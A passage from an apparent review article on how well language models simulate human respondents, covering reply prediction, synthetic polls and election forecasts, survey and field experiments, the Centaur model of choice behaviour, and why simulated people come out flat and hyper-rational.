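Before fine-tuning, the user's earlier replies helped the model a lot, but largely because they showed it what a reply on X looks like. Without them, its replies were more than four times too long. Once fine-tuning had taught it the format, the user's history reduced the distance only from 0.418 to 0.399. Nearly all of the model's success came from the post being answered and a general idea of how people reply.

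Some replies can be predicted without knowing anything about the person. When someone wrote that their father had just died, the fine-tuned model predicted "So sorry for your loss", and the real reply was almost the same. When someone complained about another pointless meeting, the model predicted "You should be grateful you have a job", but the real user sympathized.

Predictions kept improving as Schwager and colleagues added more of a user's replies, so 29 replies may be too few. In Luxembourgish, where the models were already weak, fine-tuning made their replies look more like real ones but moved the meaning further from what users had said.

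*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between style and opinion in a much larger test, with 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and messages to chatbots. Models fine-tuned to imitate users' text picked up their tone but often took the opposite side. The researchers therefore trained their own model to work out a user's stance, feelings and goals before writing. Another language model scored how well its responses matched the points the real user had made. The trained model averaged 13.2 out of 100, the best of all the models tested, compared with about 10 for the same model without the extra training. It scored 25.6, its highest score, on opinions about other people's personal problems, but only about 6 on messages to chatbots.

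People rated the simulated replies more generously than the automatic judge did. In a separate test, 111 participants wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated simulated versions of it. They gave the new model's replies an average of 6.5 out of 10 for similarity to their own. A participant may be satisfied with a reply that takes the same side for roughly the same reason, while the automatic score drops for every missing or additional point.

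Training a model to score well with such a judge can also make it worse at predicting real replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to continue everyday conversations, though not those of particular individuals. When they rewarded it for replies that a judge model considered similar to the real ones, the judge's scores rose, but the average log-probability of the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 if the model reasoned before replying. In blind comparisons, people never preferred these models' replies to the real ones. Training on the real words instead raised the log-probability to −1.72, or to −1.24 with reasoning, and people then chose the model's reply about half the time. Wu and colleagues guarded against this problem by using one judge for training and another for testing.

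A simulated reply can pass for a user's own and still differ from what the user actually said. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write replies that a judge could not tell from a particular user's. They then showed people the user's earlier messages along with one real and one simulated reply. People mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit. Yet on another set of conversations, the model's replies scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to what users had said. By contrast, GPT-5's long replies on Reddit covered many of the points users had made but sounded like an assistant.

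One could predict only whether Maria will be for or against the tax, and ignore how she will word it. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on stance has mostly classified single messages and paid little attention to the positions of the people who wrote them. Predicting Maria's position before she has written about the tax requires knowing something lasting about her, which isn't needed to recognize that a post she has already written opposes it.

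The scores for replies also have no retest to compare against, which in surveys shows how consistently people repeat their own answers. Wu and colleagues note that even the same user might not write the same reply twice, so part of the gap between 13.2 and 100 may be due to chance.

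## Can models predict the answers of groups and the results of elections?

Groups should be easier to predict than individuals because a pollster only needs to know how many people will give each answer, and mistakes about different people can cancel out. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people say the country spends too little on public transport, and a model gets 300 of the 1,000 wrong. If it misses 150 people who say "too little" and wrongly counts 150 who don't, it still predicts exactly 550. But if it misses 50 and wrongly counts 250, most of its mistakes are in the same direction, so it predicts 750, which is 20 percentage points too high.

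### Why more simulated people don't help

Write $b$ for the error that all simulated respondents share, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the random part of their answers, and $N$ for their number. The typical error of their average is then

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

A larger sample shrinks only the second term. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, $\sigma$ is 50 percentage points, which gives these typical errors:

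| Respondents | No shared error | Shared error of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

A survey of 70 randomly chosen people who all answer has a typical error of about 6 percentage points. If simulated respondents share an error of that size, adding more of them won't reduce it, so even a very large simulated sample would be no more accurate than a survey of about 70 real people.

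In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had been purely random, it would have fallen to about 2.2. The researchers work with Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people.

Simulated respondents share errors, as one would expect when the same model answers for all of them. Using several models may not help. FiftyPlusOne, which averages election polls, excludes synthetic ones. Its article *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* describes a February 2026 paper that compared models' daily answers with good polls from the 2024 US presidential campaign. Every model overestimated how favorably people saw Kamala Harris, often by a wide margin, so averaging the models would not have removed the error.

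Real polls have shared errors too, for instance when one party's supporters are less willing to answer. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls before the November midterms got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. So a synthetic sample would be useful if its shared error were no bigger than that of the polls it replaces.

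### The first synthetic samples

The best-known early result came from Argyle and colleagues in 2023. They turned the records of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into short descriptions and had a model predict each person's vote. The predictions matched 90% of the votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* But the descriptions included the party each person identified with, and most Americans vote for their party, so a rule that used party alone would also have scored high.

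An earlier report by Verasight describes a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which simulated voters reproduced the state results of the 2020 presidential election with a correlation above 0.9. That test had two weaknesses. The election was already over, so the model's training data could have included the results, and state results change so little from one election to the next that copying those from 2016 would also have given a correlation above 0.9.

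Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared how models and many groups of Americans answered opinion polls. They found large mismatches, even when they told the models which group to represent. According to Verasight's summary of the finding, such methods work much better for majority groups, especially white people.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas with demographic and political characteristics and asked how each felt about social and political groups. The averages were close to those in the election survey, but its answers varied far less than people's. The links between characteristics and feelings also often differed from those in the survey, so a researcher studying who dislikes whom, and why, could have reached the wrong conclusion even though the averages were nearly correct. The same prompt also gave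 different results over three months.

Too little variation also makes a survey look more precise than it is. Researchers usually calculate a margin of error from how much the answers vary. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the margin is half as wide as it should be, as though the survey had four times as many respondents. The margin also leaves out any error the simulated answers share.

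### What synthetic surveys get right and wrong now

Models have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, published a test of whether digital twins could reproduce surveys like its own. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal. Pew has a stake in the result because its work is interviewing people, which it considers essential to measuring opinion.

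Morris and colleagues give more detail about where such surveys fail. After three discouraging experiments, they tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 adults from anonymous census records and used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each adult's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The researchers weighted the results to match the population, as pollsters do, and compared them with real survey answers.

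The average error was 6.6 percentage points per answer option, but it varied enormously between questions.

| Question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress people would vote for | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
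| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to what chance alone would produce in a poll of 1,000 people. Morris and colleagues attribute this to party loyalty. Someone's party and past vote nearly determine whether they approve of Trump, and pollsters have published thousands of results on that question for models to learn from. The US operation in Venezuela happened after the model's training, so the model had no information about it. The synthetic poll did best on the questions for which real polls are easiest to find, which limits how much money it could save.

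Models also have trouble predicting the answers of people who have no opinion. In their first experiment, Morris and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer a question about whether to limit local zoning rules so builders could put up more homes. The model put the wrong side ahead, exaggerated the support for both sides, and produced almost no "don't know" answers. A client might have concluded that voters had made up their minds about a policy many of them had never considered.

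Non-political questions were harder still. GPT-5.2, using an earlier version of the method, had an average error of 14.5 points over 52 questions on topics such as health care, education and technology. Morris and colleagues left out questions that allowed several answers, on which the model did even worse.

Newer models and more information did not reliably help either. Adding people's voting history and their view of Trump's tariffs, and using a newer model, improved the predicted vote for Congress but worsened the estimate of Trump's approval. Having the model reason through each simulated person's party, background and media habits before answering did help, cutting the strongest version's error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

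A model can predict a total accurately and still make large errors about the groups within it. Suppose 10% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans support a policy, the two groups are equally large, and a model predicts 22% and 78%. The total is 50% either way, but the model is off by 12 points for each party. The strongest version of the synthetic poll made roughly this mistake, predicting opinion in both parties to be closer to an even split than it was. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The poll would have been less useful to a campaign deciding which voters to approach than to one that only wanted the national figure.

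Morris and colleagues tried to work out how much of the 6.6-point error came from the language model. Their estimates of people's party and other attitudes were off by about 3.6 points, and they attribute the remaining 3.0 points to the model. But errors from separate sources partly cancel, so they rarely add up this simply. If the two errors were independent, their squares would add, and the model's part would be about 5.5 points ($\sqrt{6.6^2 - 3.6^2}$). Better data about the simulated people would then reduce the error less than the subtraction suggests.

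### Asking about everyone at once

Predicting a group's overall answers may not require simulating its members. Researchers at Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products, then tried to reproduce the answers with a language model in two ways. They simulated all 996 people from demographic profiles, and they asked the model directly what share of the public would give each answer. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating the individuals produced roughly three times as much error as asking directly.

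In the invented transport example, "too little" is the most common answer in both cities and small towns. A model that gives its best guess for each person therefore predicts that everyone will say "too little", although the real share is 55%. If the model instead gives probabilities for each person, such as 45% "too little", 40% "about right" and 15% "too much" for Maria, the average over all respondents can match the real shares exactly. In the Prolific study, asking for probabilities cut the error of the simulated individuals by 35% to 48%.

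Giving the model transcripts of interviews with the participants also helped. Without the transcripts, its answers varied much less than real people's. The transcripts halved this gap, but the simulation still did worse than the single guess about the whole public. No method was as accurate as a second sample of real people.

One of the worst methods for reproducing the share of people who gave each answer was among the best at picking the most popular answer. If most people say "too little", a model that predicts this answer for everyone gets the winner right but the shares badly wrong. Such a model might be good enough for a company choosing between two slogans, but not for someone who needs to know whether a tax will pass with 52% or fail with 48%.

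### Fourteen Senate races

Upcoming elections are a good test because the results can't be in the model's training data. Verasight predicted 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before the vote on November 3, 2026. For each state, it drew 1,000 personas from a detailed breakdown of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

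Verasight compared these forecasts with the averages of real polls on the same day. It scored both on the margin between the two parties, using early returns from two days after the election. The main score was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and so gives large misses more weight.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
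| Average lean toward Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners predicted correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

With a lean of 5.7 points, the forecast would on average show a Democrat who won by 4 points losing by 1.7. The mean squared error equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so the table also shows how much of the error was common to all the races. The lean accounts for 47% of the squared error in the synthetic forecasts ($5.7^2/8.3^2$) and 35% in the polls. Without their leans, the synthetic forecasts would have been off by about 6.0 points and the polls by 5.1, so more than half the difference in accuracy came from the synthetic forecasts' larger lean.

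The simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents who lean to neither party and people who hadn't voted in 2024. This may be because the personas were tied to the 2024 results, which had been good for Republicans, and the model lacked information about how far voters had since moved away from the party. If so, some of the error came from Verasight's data. Comparing the simulation with a forecast that repeated each state's 2024 result would show how much the language model added.

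Subtracting a fixed amount from future forecasts wouldn't be a safe way to correct them. In the 2024 comparison, models were too favorable to the Democratic candidate, while Verasight's simulated voters in 2026 were too Republican. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, but a correction learned from the first would have increased the error in the second.

Verasight has an interest in this result, since synthetic polls compete with the surveys it sells, but it fixed the forecasts before the election and used a publicly documented method. The small sample is a bigger problem. It covers only 14 races, and errors in different states tend to go the same way. Calling one more winner correctly therefore means little, and real polls might not beat synthetic ones by the same margin again. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that synthetic polls can already replace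 real ones, even in elections, where party loyalty should make people relatively easy to predict.

### The case for synthetic respondents

Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes the best evidence on the other side. Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics led the study with Ben Warner, who works both there and at Electric Twin, a company that offers synthetic audiences. They ran the same survey on several online platforms, using the same participant quotas, and also gave it to Electric Twin's simulated audience. CMOtech Asia reports that the simulated answers fell within the range of the human samples on most questions.

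But that range was wide. Estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points between platforms, even after the researchers removed bots, duplicate accounts and people who failed attention checks. If one human sample puts a party at 30% and another at 50%, an estimate of 45% from a synthetic sample is within the range, even if the true figure is 32%. The study is at least as strong evidence that some online samples are poor as it is that the synthetic one is good.

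Still, for many companies the realistic alternative to a synthetic sample is a cheap online one, and the synthetic sample may sometimes be no worse. Synthetic samples compare less well with surveys like those of the Pew Research Center, which invites people at randomly selected home addresses instead of letting volunteers sign up. The Electric Twin study's conclusion, like those of the Prolific and Verasight studies, suits the company involved, so tests by academics with no product to sell would be stronger evidence than another study from either side.

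### Consistent but wrong

*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary from a German economics research network, explains why a client can't check a synthetic survey by running it again. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat three times, a week apart, with human participants from Prolific. They also produced 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and compared the results on 123 survey variables.

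The researchers created the simulated respondents in three ways. When they generated a whole batch with a single prompt, the results passed 59% of the checks for consistency between weeks. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. The best method, which created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, produced results that passed 86%, almost the same as the 87% for the human samples. But in nearly all versions, the average agreement between synthetic and human answers was below 0.50 on a scale where 1 is best.

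So careful methods can largely fix the instability that Bisbee and colleagues found, without making the answers much more like people's. Researchers can detect random error by repeating a run, because it changes each time, but they can detect an error shared by every run only by comparing the answers with those of real people. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable across runs, while opinions of particular products and the relationships between variables, which market researchers often care about most, were less so.

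### Why simulated groups come out flat

Researchers describe simulated groups as "flattened" when their members differ less from one another than real members do. Findings on differences between groups appear to conflict. Pew found that models exaggerate these differences, while Verasight's Senate test found that models mostly get their direction right but understate their size. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models exaggerated differences on some topics and understated them on others.

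Flattening within groups can either widen or shrink the gaps between them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes to a question. If every simulated person gives the typical answer for their group, everyone in the first says yes and everyone in the second says no, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 65% and 55%, everyone in both groups says yes and the gap disappears. How researchers ask for the answers probably matters too. Verasight asked for probabilities, and when a model's prediction for a group is uncertain, its probabilities may be too close to an even split, which also shrinks the gaps.

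Ratto found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This can happen even when a model correctly predicts the direction of a difference between groups. If 52% of women and 48% of men support a policy, predicting 50% for both is off by 2 points each, while predicting 60% for women and 40% for men is off by 8 points each.

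The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions about people's own lives, such as whether they could get access to services, the models' answers lacked the group differences that the surveys had found. A government that used simulated residents to plan a clinic could therefore overlook people who have trouble reaching one.

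One cause is that training text rarely identifies its writer. When a text mentions a group, the writer is often an outsider. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Angelina Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four models and 3,200 participants, covering 16 demographic identities. For some identities, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like what its members wrote about themselves. The models' answers were also less varied than people's.

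The other main cause is that models tend to give one best answer, which post-training may encourage. Asking for probabilities can bring back some of the lost variety. But it can't make up for training text that contains little of what a group's members say about themselves, so researchers still have to ask them.

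## Can models predict how people behave in experiments?

Suppose a county wants to know whether a letter about its buses would increase support for the sales tax. It sends the letter to a random half of the residents and then asks everyone about the tax. Support is 50% among residents who weren't sent the letter and 54% among those who were. The difference of 4 percentage points is the letter's average treatment effect. A model that predicts 60% and 64% overestimates support by 10 points in both groups, but it predicts the effect exactly because the equal errors cancel when one percentage is subtracted from the other.

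So a model with the kind of shared error that makes a synthetic poll inaccurate can still predict the result of an experiment. It doesn't have to predict how individuals differ either. The twins reproduced the effect of describing options as gains or losses, even though they couldn't rank people. Predicting which option Maria will choose is a separate task, and researchers have built other models for it.

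The errors don't always cancel. Zhang and Ma describe an argument by Gui and Toubia that changing one detail in a prompt can change other things about the simulated situation. Suppose a researcher tells some simulated residents that a monthly bus pass costs $30 and others that it costs $120. The price may lead the model to answer as if the first group lived in a small town and the second in a rich city. The difference between their answers would then reflect both the price and the place. Random assignment prevents this in a real experiment.

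### Seventy survey experiments

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, tested predictions of the average effects in 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. All the experiments used nationally representative US samples and had plans registered in advance. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of an experiment. The researchers compared the simulated answers across versions to get 469 predicted effects, then checked these against the real ones.

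The predicted and real effects were strongly correlated, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so having the results in its training data can't explain it. Models with downloadable weights also did well. This ability was fairly new. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier test on one large study of emotions and gender, with a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

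But GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the 70 experiments. A correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't detect this kind of error.

| Letter about | Real effect, in points | Predicted effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who can't drive | 1 | 2 |
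| Less traffic | 2 | 4 |
| Lower fares | 4 | 8 |

The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in proportion to the real effects. They would be good enough for choosing the best letter, but not for deciding whether a letter is worth the postage. They would also lead researchers to recruit too few people for a real experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to $1/\text{effect}^2$, so a researcher who expects 8 points when the truth is 4 will recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Halving the next set of predictions would correct them only if they were inflated by the same factor.

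One plausible reason for the inflation is that simulated readers react too uniformly. Many real residents will skim the letter or keep their existing opinion, while a model may give nearly every simulated resident the reaction the letter seems designed to produce.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these effects but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A researcher with twenty possible letters could use both to pick a few for a real trial. Someone could also use a model to pick harmful messages. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could identify which existing posts were likely to make people less willing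 to get vaccinated. GPT-4 may refuse to write anti-vaccine propaganda, but Bickley warns that blocking requests for harmful text doesn't prevent people from using the model to select existing posts.

### Real behavior, and who responds most

The 70 experiments measured answers to survey questions, whereas field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they donate after receiving a letter. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used a model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, and 78% of the predictions were correct. Accuracy varied widely and was particularly low for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known publications, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

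An average effect can hide large differences between people. The letter might persuade residents who ride the bus and annoy those who drive. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on another. The paper *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

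Some of these failures may be due to noise in the original experiments. If bus riders and drivers each make up half of the sample, the margin of error for the difference between their effects is twice that for the overall effect. Experiments will therefore sometimes find a difference by chance, and a model that correctly predicts no difference will appear to be wrong.

In the MIT doctoral dissertation *Language Models as Opinion Models*, Brannon (2025) tried to predict who would respond most to persuasion. No one can observe how much the letter changed Maria's mind, because she can't both receive it and not receive it. Researchers can only compare people like her who received it with people like her who did not. Across 28 randomized experiments, methods based on language models predicted these differences better than a combination of strong conventional methods, without any training on the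 experiments.

Fine-tuning on news coverage from the time of the experiments raised performance to more than three times the baseline. But the gains weakened on experiments and demographic groups not in the training data. Brannon sees this as support for theories in which persuasion depends on context. If that is right, a model trained on responses to last year's letters may poorly predict who will respond to a new one.

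### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model built to predict a participant's choices one by one. They compiled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees after each choice how many points it gave. Other experiments test memory, planning or how people learn to sort objects into categories.

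Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 90% of the participants. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training, they counted only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so the model wasn't trained to write instructions.

They scored the models by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. This is the surprise measure used for tweets, but with a different logarithm. The next table shows $e^{-L}$, the typical probability that corresponds to an average of $L$. Researchers had designed the psychological models in the last column for the particular type of task.

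| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the 160 experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

In the first test, which used new participants, Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one experiment. The second test used a task from the training data but replaced its spaceships with magic carpets. The last test came from a field that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. Fine-tuning still helped there, but the typical probability Centaur assigned to people's answers was less than one in five.

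Unlike a digital twin, Centaur usually has no interview or survey record of a person, only the choices they have already made in the same session. If Maria tends to switch machines after a loss, Centaur can use that to predict her next choice. But Oh and Gobet (2026) point out in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the dataset does not follow any one person across different experiments. It therefore can't show whether someone's behavior in one task helps to predict their behavior in another. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because its training had little to do with using a long survey record.

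### Predicting one choice and producing a hundred

A model that predicts a person's next choice well can still behave unlike a person when it plays on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a game of 100 choices between two machines. The first machine pays 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 choices the odds swap without warning. Suppose Maria starts on the first machine and switches once, soon after the swap. The rule "she will do what she did last time" predicts 98 of her 99 later choices. But a simulated player that applies this rule to its own previous choices never switches.

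Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on this game. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, although the choices came from a simple learning model instead of real people. But when the models made their own choices, Llama's play looked more like the learning model's. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end.

Binz and colleagues had anticipated this objection and let Centaur play several games alone. In one of them, players choose between two machines either once or six times. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and Centaur explored uncertain machines about as much as people did. People explore more when they have six choices than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn, and their choices improve as the game goes on. Namazova and colleagues studied the same game and found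 that Centaur showed neither pattern clearly. The two groups disagree partly because they used different measures, and players can earn similar totals through quite different sequences of choices. Binz and colleagues compared total points and an overall estimate of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine at each stage.

Centaur also did poorly on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Players must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. For researchers who want to test a new experiment on simulated participants, these failures matter more than Centaur's good scores for predicting the next choice.

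### Does Centaur use the task or only the pattern of choices?

Other critics suspected that Centaur predicts choices without using much of what participants see. Oh and Gobet describe two 2025 studies, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding, in which Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the participants' earlier choices. A person who hadn't read the instructions would often not know what to do. However, each study covered only four experiments.

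Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 themselves. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived each change to the prompt:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, $\ln k$ is the score for random guessing, and $L$ is the model's average surprisal with either the changed or the full prompt.

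| Prompt | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Details of the task and its feedback replaced by vague phrases | −12% |
| Earlier choices only | −26% |

Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. But when phrases such as "some points" replaced the actual numbers, the models did worse than random guessing. Their predictions evidently depended on what the participants had seen, at least in most tasks. However, the models had not been trained on such vague prompts, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity. Training a new model on the choices alone would show more directly how much those choices can predict.

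Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, from 135 million to 14 billion weights. Size hardly affected how accurately the models predicted new participants' choices in familiar experiments, and with suitable training a model with 0.6 billion weights matched their version of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Size may have mattered little because the models are close to the limit that chance in people's choices places on accuracy, and Oh and Gobet propose using them to estimate that limit. But the training method could also have stopped improving the models, or they could lack information about the participants that a longer record would contain.

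On 18 new experiments, the larger models predicted clearly better than the smaller ones, with no sign of a limit. But only three of the fourteen models predicted people's choices better than the best model without fine-tuning, whereas all fourteen had done so on familiar experiments. Most of the models had therefore learned a lot about those 160 familiar experiments but little that carried over to new ones. Centaur's developers have since helped to assemble Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large, which may improve predictions of new experiments.

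Some critics also deny that a good prediction explains anything. In one of Centaur's tasks, a person's first choice affects which options come next, and according to theories of learning, people keep track of this connection. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur matches people's choices in this task without any explicit mechanism for doing so. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories of the mind. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator doesn't have to be one, since AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold.

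Centaur can still be useful for developing theories if the new task is similar to those it was trained on. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to look for theories that would also hold for people, and found the simulated choices useful in a decision task closely related to the training data. Participants in that task got no feedback and each decision was independent of the last, so the weakness that Namazova and colleagues had found could have little effect. The paper recommends using human participants when a task is less similar to Centaur's training data.

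### Learning from other social science experiments

Most of Psych-101 consists of games and laboratory tasks. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected data closer to the letter about the buses. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on these answers. In experiments new to the model, its distribution of answers matched people's 36% better than the original model's did. But Ahn and colleagues found such models almost useless for telling participants apart, so the training may help predict the result of an experiment without helping predict Maria's answers.

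Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a newer model, Chiron, both to predict individual behavior and to match the distribution of people's answers. Its predictions of individuals were up to 28% better than those of leading general models, and it reduced the error in estimated effect sizes by 82% to 94%. If a letter's real effect is 2 points and a model predicts 4, cutting the error by that much would give a prediction between 2.1 and 2.4, which would remove most of the inflation. The improvement of up to 28% in predicting individuals is harder to judge, because the general models' scores could have been very low.

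### How many people's data is a model worth?

It is hard to compare a correlation from one study with a percentage from another. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure with a more practical unit, the number of people whose data the model replaces. They take a standard statistical method and train it on data from more and more people until it predicts as well as the language model. The smallest number that suffices is the model's equivalent sample size:

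$$N^* = \min \{N : e_N \le e_{\text{LLM}}\}$$

Here $e_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model's average error and $e_N$ is the expected error of the statistical method after training on $N$ people. Suppose a model gets 20% of people wrong, and the statistical method gets 26% wrong after training on 100 people, 22% after 300 and 20% after 600. The model's equivalent sample size is then 600.

Gao and colleagues applied this to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They gave a language model facts about each person, such as age, occupation, education and family, and asked it to answer as that person. The language model predicted whether someone owned a home about as well as a simple model fitted to data from 600 people, but it predicted hourly wages only as well as one fitted to data from about 20.

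The equivalent sample size depends on the statistical method used for comparison. A poor method needs more data to match the language model, which makes the model look better, so Gao and colleagues recommend using a method well suited to the problem. A large equivalent sample size also doesn't show that the model predicts individuals well. Suppose the facts about a person don't help predict the outcome, and a language model predicts the exact average for everyone. Any method trained on a limited sample would do worse, because it would get the average slightly wrong. The language model's equivalent sample size would then be infinite, even though its predictions don't distinguish between people.

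The mega-study's comparison of twins with a classifier was the same kind of test. Gao and colleagues also extend their measure to predictions of who will respond most to a treatment. A county could then estimate the size of the letter trial that a model could replace.

### Why simulated people are too rational

Imagine a game in which a light turns green 70% of the time and red 30%, in random order. A player earns a dollar for each correct guess. Someone who always guesses green earns $70 on average in 100 rounds. Many people instead guess green about 70% of the time and red about 30%, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right with probability

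$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

and earn only $58. Always guessing green is the textbook rational choice, but a model that predicts it for everybody will be wrong about everyone who matches.

Zhang and Ma found this error in digital twins of the people in Twin-2K-500. In that dataset's probability-matching task, 30% of the participants chose the strategy that earns the most, while all the models chose it. This is hyper-rationality, in which simulated people's choices are closer to the textbook rational choice than real people's are. The models gave the correct solution to the problem when their task was to predict what a particular person would do.

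On the vaccine question, the twins again refused far less often than people did. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused, depending on the model, compared with 45% of people. Of the 16 well-known effects that Zhang and Ma looked for, Gemma 4 reproduced 5, two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced 7, and the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Yet the two older DeepSeek models had the highest average accuracy, at about 72%, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed that V4-Flash was much better at reproducing human biases.

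Hyper-rationality doesn't explain every failure. People tend to continue with a project because they have already spent money on it, but all but one of the models showed the opposite tendency. People also tend to judge risky things as less beneficial, while the twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max rated them as more beneficial. Neither of these departures from human behavior is obviously more rational.

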